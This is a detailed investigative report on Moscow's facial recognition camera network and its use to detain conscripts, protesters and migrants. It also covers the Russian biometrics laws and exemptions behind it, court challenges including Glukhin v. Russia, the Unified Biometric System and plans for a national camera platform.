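Maxim Loktev, Moscow's chief enlistment officer, confirmed in April 2023 that the city was using video monitoring to determine where conscripts live, because many were not at their registered addresses (Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023)). He was describing a search for addresses, not the detention of men in the metro.

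Reports of metro detentions became more common from late 2024. A young bank worker told AFP that he had avoided the metro for weeks, then took it one evening because traffic was heavy. Two officers entered his carriage at the next station, and he was in a military unit within three days. In spring 2025, Moscow police used lists of names in their raids, and most of the men detained had been identified through CCTV, according to EUAA's *4.2.6. Conscription quotas and raids*, which draws on reports by groups that help conscripts.

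Police also detained men who had deferrals or exemptions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* describes a student who was entitled to defer his service and had a mental health exemption. Officers took him from the metro to a conscription point, and officials deferred his service only after his father brought the medical papers and a psychiatric hospital saw him. A lawyer told the paper that changes to the law in 2023 had made it legal for police to track down conscripts with CCTV. However, an enlistment office is not allowed to give a man a medical examination, bring him before a draft commission and send him to a conscription point all in one day.

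The most detailed case involving a man who was lawfully contesting his call-up is from October 2025. The rights group Civil Alliance of Russia said that police detained a 19-year-old client at Timiryazevskaya station, where he had gone to meet his girlfriend. He had challenged his spring draft order out of court and was preparing a lawsuit. The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders* reports that officials held him for three days at an assembly point on Ugreshskaya Street and pressed him to take a medical examination. Oleg Filatchev, who heads the group, said that when a man appeals, the enlistment office marks him in government databases as if he were a draft dodger (The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription*).

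The young man said by phone that about 20 others at the assembly point had been caught the same way. He may have meant only that cameras had found them, not that they all had appeals pending, and the number comes from him alone. But other rights groups reported similar metro detentions that month, so the case was probably not isolated.

Detentions continued in 2026. The anti-war project Idite Lesom ("Get Lost") received six complaints about Moscow raids between 13 and 21 October, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported. One concerned a man whose family said he had a medical exemption because of a metal plate in his leg. RFE/RL's Russian service reported that human rights workers counted about 50 detentions they considered illegal in Moscow and St Petersburg that month. Police made these detentions in the metro, outside homes and in public service centres, so the total is not a count of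 facial recognition cases.

### Does the electronic draft register feed the cameras?

There is no public proof of a direct link between Sfera and Russia's new electronic military register. The register began in three regions in November 2024 and collects men's addresses, jobs, health records and police records. Border officers use it to stop men with a summons from leaving the country, according to EUAA's *4.2.2. Electronic military register*. For Filatchev's account to be true, enlistment offices need only pass names to the police, which they could do without an automatic link.

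Moscow moved to electronic-only draft notices in autumn 2025. A notice counts as delivered once it is online, so a man could become a draft evader without having read it. If the draft system were automatically linked to the city's cameras, the facial recognition network could start searching for him before anyone had checked whether he had an exemption or an appeal.

The Interior Ministry has already used face recognition to find people listed in another register. In August 2026 it announced that police had detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro, all listed in its "register of controlled persons" for immigration violations (RFE/RL's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* (2026), "Russia's Interior Ministry reports detaining 140 migrants in the Moscow metro"). The ministry didn't explain the technology, but its video showed officers checking face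 matches in an app. The ministry called the operation a successful experiment and promised to repeat it regularly, including in other regions. A similar search for men in the draft register therefore looks technically feasible.

### What do the authorities say?

Officials present the cameras as a way to catch criminals and find missing people. During the 2026 election campaign, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in an interview that face recognition had helped detain 30,000 people, the latest total available, as reported in Vesti's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* ("Sobyanin reports 30,000 detained thanks to face recognition"). The Moscow Department of Transport's *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Moscow’s Transport and Road Safety* gives an earlier, undated total.

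| Period | Area | Wanted people | Missing people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to March 2021 | Metro | About 900 detained | 25 children and minors |
| January to early June 2021 | Metro | 1,032 people detected, including 21 accused of particularly serious crimes | 115 |
| 2021 | City camera system | 7,000 detained | Over 1,000 |
| September 2020 to about 2025 | Metro | Over 11,000 detained | Over 1,500, including 300 children |
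| Year to August 2026 | 60 regions using Sfera | Over 30,000 detained | No figure given |

Finding 300 missing children is a real benefit, and a system this large very likely also catches dangerous people. Kichigin said the early arrests involved drug trafficking, theft and grievous bodily harm. However, the figures count detentions, not convictions or solved crimes, and they don't show how many of the "wanted" were protesters or men sought by the army. The 30,000 figure also covers much more than Moscow.

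Sobyanin said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries in Moscow had fallen to a small fraction of earlier levels. He gave the police most of the credit but said they could not have done it without modern technology. Putin also said in November 2026 that face recognition had helped to reduce crime in the city, according to Moscow 24. The cameras may well have contributed, but testing that would require comparing Moscow with similar cities that had fewer cameras, or comparing these crimes with ones that cameras rarely record. Neither the Interior Ministry nor the mayor's office answered Reuters' questions about the detention of protesters.

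## What limits police use, and could the two systems be joined?

Russian law requires written consent to process a person's biometrics, but it exempts nearly everything that police do with Moscow's cameras. Article 11 of the general law on personal data, 152-FZ, sets the consent rule, and Article 11(2) exempts the administration of justice, defence, security, counter-terrorism, transport security, anti-corruption work and "operational-search activities", the Russian term for detective work such as surveillance. In December 2024 President Putin signed a law that added criminal proceedings to the exemptions from September 2025, according to www1.ru's *Russia expands grounds for processing biometrics without consent* (2024).

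Law 572-FZ, which governs the EBS, has similar gaps. Mitianov explains that Article 1(2) largely repeats the older law's exceptions and adds others, including intelligence work, migration records, identity documents and public health. The right to withdraw consent and have samples destroyed therefore doesn't extend to a police watchlist.

If a woman in Moscow withdraws from the EBS and the operator destroys her photograph and voice recording, she can no longer pay her metro fare by face. But a camera at the gates still films her, and Sfera still checks her face against the watchlist. If police have put her on that list, their picture of her may well come from her passport, and withdrawing from the EBS does not remove it.

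Russian law contains one real limit. In 1998 the Constitutional Court ruled that police may carry out operational-search activities only in connection with criminal offences, and must stop if the offence turns out not to be criminal. Many protest offences are administrative, as traffic violations are, so the exception for operational-search activities shouldn't cover them.

Police have other legal routes, however. The Police Act lets them request personal data when they investigate administrative offences. A government decree of April 2017 required the highest-security metro stations to have video systems that could identify "target persons", keep recordings for at least 30 days and give police and the FSB access.

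It is harder to say which rule covers preventive detention, where there is no new offence to investigate. Police could cite the security or transport security exception, since both are broad.

### The challenges in Moscow's courts

Alyona Popova, a lawyer and women's rights activist, tried to enforce the consent rule. A court had fined her 20,000 roubles for a one-person picket near the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, after examining video that showed her face at 32 times its original size, according to Belsat's *Russian court refuses to ban facial recognition system in Moscow*. She believed police had used face recognition to identify her. In October 2019 she sued the city government, arguing that it was processing citizens' biometrics without written consent and violating the constitutional right to privacy, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial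 Recognition Technology* (2019).

Moscow's Savyolovsky district court rejected Popova's claim on 6 November 2019. Mitianov cites the ruling when discussing police cameras, which he places under Article 11(2)'s exceptions to the consent requirement. If the court reasoned the same way, Popova lost because police didn't need her consent, and the judge didn't have to decide whether scanning every passer-by was a proportionate way to find a few suspects.

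Popova then sued again, with the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, over face recognition at protests and other mass events. The court dismissed that case too. Her lawyer concluded that people in Russia had no legal defence against the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow court dismisses lawsuit to ban facial biometrics surveillance in the city*. In July 2020, Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged* reported that the two had complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Another Muscovite, Nikolay Glukhin, had already applied to that court.

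### Glukhin v. Russia

*Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, calls the judgment in Glukhin's case the European Court of Human Rights' first on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights. The facts below come from that judgment, *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

On 23 August 2019 Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on protests. The next day, police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in the pictures identified him, but by 26 August officers had his name and home address. In their report, they attributed this to "operational-search activities", which they didn't describe.

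Police arrested Glukhin at a metro station on 30 August. He said they told him the metro's face recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not giving notice of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

The Russian government argued that Glukhin had committed an offence, that the police had acted lawfully, and that he was not on any wanted list. It didn't answer the judges' direct question about whether police had used face recognition. If the metro cameras did find him, someone must have added his picture to the system's watchlist, which would mean the watchlist wasn't limited to people who were officially wanted.

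Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition software, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges still accepted his account, because police had identified him in under two days, the government offered no other explanation, and its lawyers had relied on the decree about metro cameras. The judges' inference is reasonable, but the judgment doesn't establish exactly which system found him or how.

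On 4 July 2023 the judges unanimously found two violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, one of which concerned freedom of expression. Glukhin's demonstration had been peaceful and caused no disruption, and the Russian courts had given no good reason to punish him beyond the missing notice.

The other violation was of the right to private life. The judges accepted that the police had some basis in Russian law, though not in the rules on operational-search activities. They had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law, which did not limit who police could target or for what purpose. The government also did not point to any procedure for authorising a search, supervising it or storing the results.

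The judges found a violation regardless of those doubts, because using such an intrusive technology over a minor, peaceful offence was not "necessary in a democratic society". They required the strongest justification for live face recognition, and warned that using it against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting.

The judgment covers only Glukhin's treatment and doesn't make police face recognition unlawful in general. The judges accepted that modern identification methods help to fight organised crime and terrorism. A robbery suspect found through the cameras would have a much weaker case than Glukhin.

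### Why outside pressure has had little effect

The judges ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs within three months of 4 October 2023, when the judgment became final. But Russia had left the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs, in 2022, and its government had sent the judges nothing since March of that year. The court considers Russia still bound by judgments on earlier events, but it can't collect the money itself, and Russia can no longer be expelled for not paying.

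The court also has no jurisdiction over events from 16 September 2022 onwards, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. This does not exclude Moscow's detentions on Victory Day, Russia Day and Flag Day that year, but it does exclude the case of the man whom police stopped at Krasnye Vorota station on 30 September and those of the men whom police caught for the army after the mobilisation began.

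Sanctions have been another form of pressure. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned NtechLab, partly because police had used its software to catch men avoiding mobilisation, according to Meduza's *'These wonderful cameras'*. Sanctions can cut a company off from European money and customers, but NtechLab's most important customer is the Russian state, and Rostec was still promoting NtechLab's FindFace software in 2026. Sanctioned suppliers do not necessarily lose Moscow's business either, since the city's 2022 contracts included a product from Synesis despite Western sanctions.

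### Can police get data from the Unified Biometric System?

In May 2024 Mintsifry denied media reports that the authorities were using the EBS to search for people. It said that such use was illegal and technically impossible, that the system was not connected to city cameras, and that police could not use it in operational-search activities. www1.ru reported the statement in *Минцифры опровергло использование Единой биометрической системы для розыска людей* ("Mintsifry denies use of the Unified Biometric System to search for people").

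The denial believably describes how the systems are set up. Mitianov's *Limitations of Public-Law Protection of Biometrics* (2025) also describes police biometrics as a separate category, which agencies process in their own specialised databases. There is no documented case of a Moscow camera searching the EBS directly.

The legal part of the denial is weaker. Mintsifry cited 572-FZ's rule that enrolment is voluntary, but that rule does not ban giving enrolled people's data to the police. Parliament had provided for such transfers from the start. In December 2017 the State Duma approved at second reading a bill requiring operators of remote identification systems to give biometrics to authorised agencies without the person's consent, according to Meduza's *New draft legislation would grant Russian law enforcement sweeping access* (2017).

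Critics objected that bank customers had given their biometric data for a different purpose. Elman Mekhtiev, of the Russian Association of Banks, replied that law-abiding people had no reason to worry (The Moscow Times, *Russia to grant police access to bank customers' biometric data*, 2017). A year later, the government adopted a procedure that let the Interior Ministry and the FSB request data from the Unified Biometric System for law enforcement and other purposes.

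Those rules predate 572-FZ. Riddle Russia argues that the newer law gives the FSB and other security agencies "free access" to biometrics. "Free" may be too strong, since the 2018 procedure required agencies to make requests for stated purposes. But if the duty to answer those requests remains in force, an investigator could obtain a suspect's photograph from the EBS and load it into the camera system. Mintsifry's claim that police cannot use the EBS in their investigations would then be wrong, even without a technical link between the two systems.

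A transfer would not be technically difficult either. Facial recognition programs from different companies usually produce vectors that can't be compared with each other, but the EBS also keeps the original photographs. Police could run those through their own software, as they already do with passport pictures. "Technically impossible" can therefore mean only that nobody has built the connection, or that the EBS has safeguards against bulk copying.

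A full link would be useful for naming one protester in a photograph, but not for naming everyone who enters the metro. At one false match per million comparisons, checking one unknown face against the 55 million people in the EBS would produce about 55 wrong candidates, which an officer could sort through by hand. Checking a million metro passengers a day would produce about 55 million wrong candidates a day, or 55,000 with software a thousand times more accurate.

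Police can already attempt the first task with passport photographs, which cover far more citizens than the EBS does. The EBS would mainly add newer pictures and voice recordings. The recordings could help more, because passport files contain no voice samples to compare with a phone call.

### What happens to foreigners' data?

The two systems come closest to sharing data in the case of foreigners. According to Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation that has examined official documents on the subject, a November 2024 decree requires visa applicants' photographs and personal details to be sent to the state login system and the EBS. The applicants' details also go into the state migration database, which the security agencies use. Applying for a visa therefore puts a person's data in the EBS, which Mintsifry presents as voluntary.

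Visitors who don't need a visa can apply to enter through the ruID app, which collects a photograph, fingerprints and a voice sample. The government seems to have planned to make applying through the app compulsory from 30 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Mintsifry wrote that border officers would not yet turn people away for failing to apply, and Memorial suspects that the app wasn't ready. FSB border officers take biometrics again on arrival, and anyone who refuses cannot enter.

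The app's data goes into a "digital profile", a file that can also contain a person's address, work, taxes and border crossings. Memorial found no clear limits on which agencies can open the profile or what they can use it for. The EBS accepts only faces and voices, so the fingerprints must be stored elsewhere.

Memorial also says that biometrics collected from visa applicants and at the border help extend face recognition on street cameras. Police can do this without the EBS by using the migration database, which Article 1(2) leaves outside 572-FZ. That database is an obvious possible source of the pictures police used in August 2026 to find about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro, although the Interior Ministry did not say where the pictures came from.

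### Is Russia building a national camera network?

Mintsifry plans to connect cameras to each other rather than to the EBS. In November 2023 its head, Maksut Shadaev, proposed a platform that would collect video from regional systems and the entrances of apartment blocks, and analyse it with face recognition. Russian cities had 1.2 million cameras at the time. Meduza's *Russian ministry proposes five-million-camera unified surveillance system* reports that the ministry expected five million by 2030 and predicted that police would solve 30% more crimes as a result. Residents would pay for the cameras at their entrances through their service charges, according to The Bell's *Russian authorities forced to save money on video surveillance*.

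The budget has shrunk with each version of the plan:

| Version | Estimated cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ministry, 2020–22 | 97 billion roubles | Officials rejected it as too expensive |
| Mintsifry, 2023 | 12 billion for the platform | Officials rejected it as too expensive |
| Mintsifry, 2025 | About 2 billion | The ministry planned a launch that year |

An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that the system would really cost 60 to 72 billion roubles, five or six times the 12 billion figure, because it would need so much computing power. A budget of 2 billion therefore suggests a much smaller project than the one Shadaev described. www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development to create a video surveillance platform* adds that most existing cameras have low resolution and that only half feed into centralised systems. Mintsifry does not appear to have announced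 a launch since.

Leaked Kremlin documents, which the news agency Delfi Estonia obtained at the end of 2023, describe two linked projects with a more political purpose. According to Meduza, one was a service to collect and process video from across Russia, and the other was a centre to search the results for "objects of interest". Together they were meant to detect threats and "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". The work went to GlavNIVTs, a secretive computing centre under the presidential administration. Mintsifry and Rostelecom were to pay for the video service, with Mintsifry providing 989 million roubles in 2024.

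Both funders also have a role in the EBS, which would make a future link easier to organise. However, the projects that Meduza describes are for processing video, and having backers in common is not evidence that the two systems share data.

A November 2023 resolution by the Russian-controlled government of Crimea shows how regional cameras would feed the federal service. Cameras in crowded places would count people and sort them into categories. Road cameras would read number plates. A third group, which the FSB and the Interior Ministry would help install, would turn faces into biometric templates so investigators could identify people. Mitianov points out that Russian law has no rules on sorting people by their biometrics. He proposes restrictions for businesses but would exempt the police, so his reform would not cover the crowd cameras if police ran them.

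A source close to Mintsifry told Meduza that the system would start working only between 2025 and 2035, and that its funding was barely enough. Moscow's information technology department could plausibly have built a national system instead. Kommersant reported in October 2022 that the department planned to collect video from across the country, but this didn't happen. The source explained that the city had a "tentative truce" with the federal government, which left Moscow's projects alone as long as the city didn't push them as far as it could.

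Police could search for faces nationally even if high costs delay a national video archive. A face vector of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so a watchlist of a million faces would take up about two gigabytes. The Interior Ministry could send the list to every region that used compatible software, and each region could search its own video and send back only the matches. Sfera was operating in 60 regions by August 2026, but the authorities have not said whether those regions share a watchlist.
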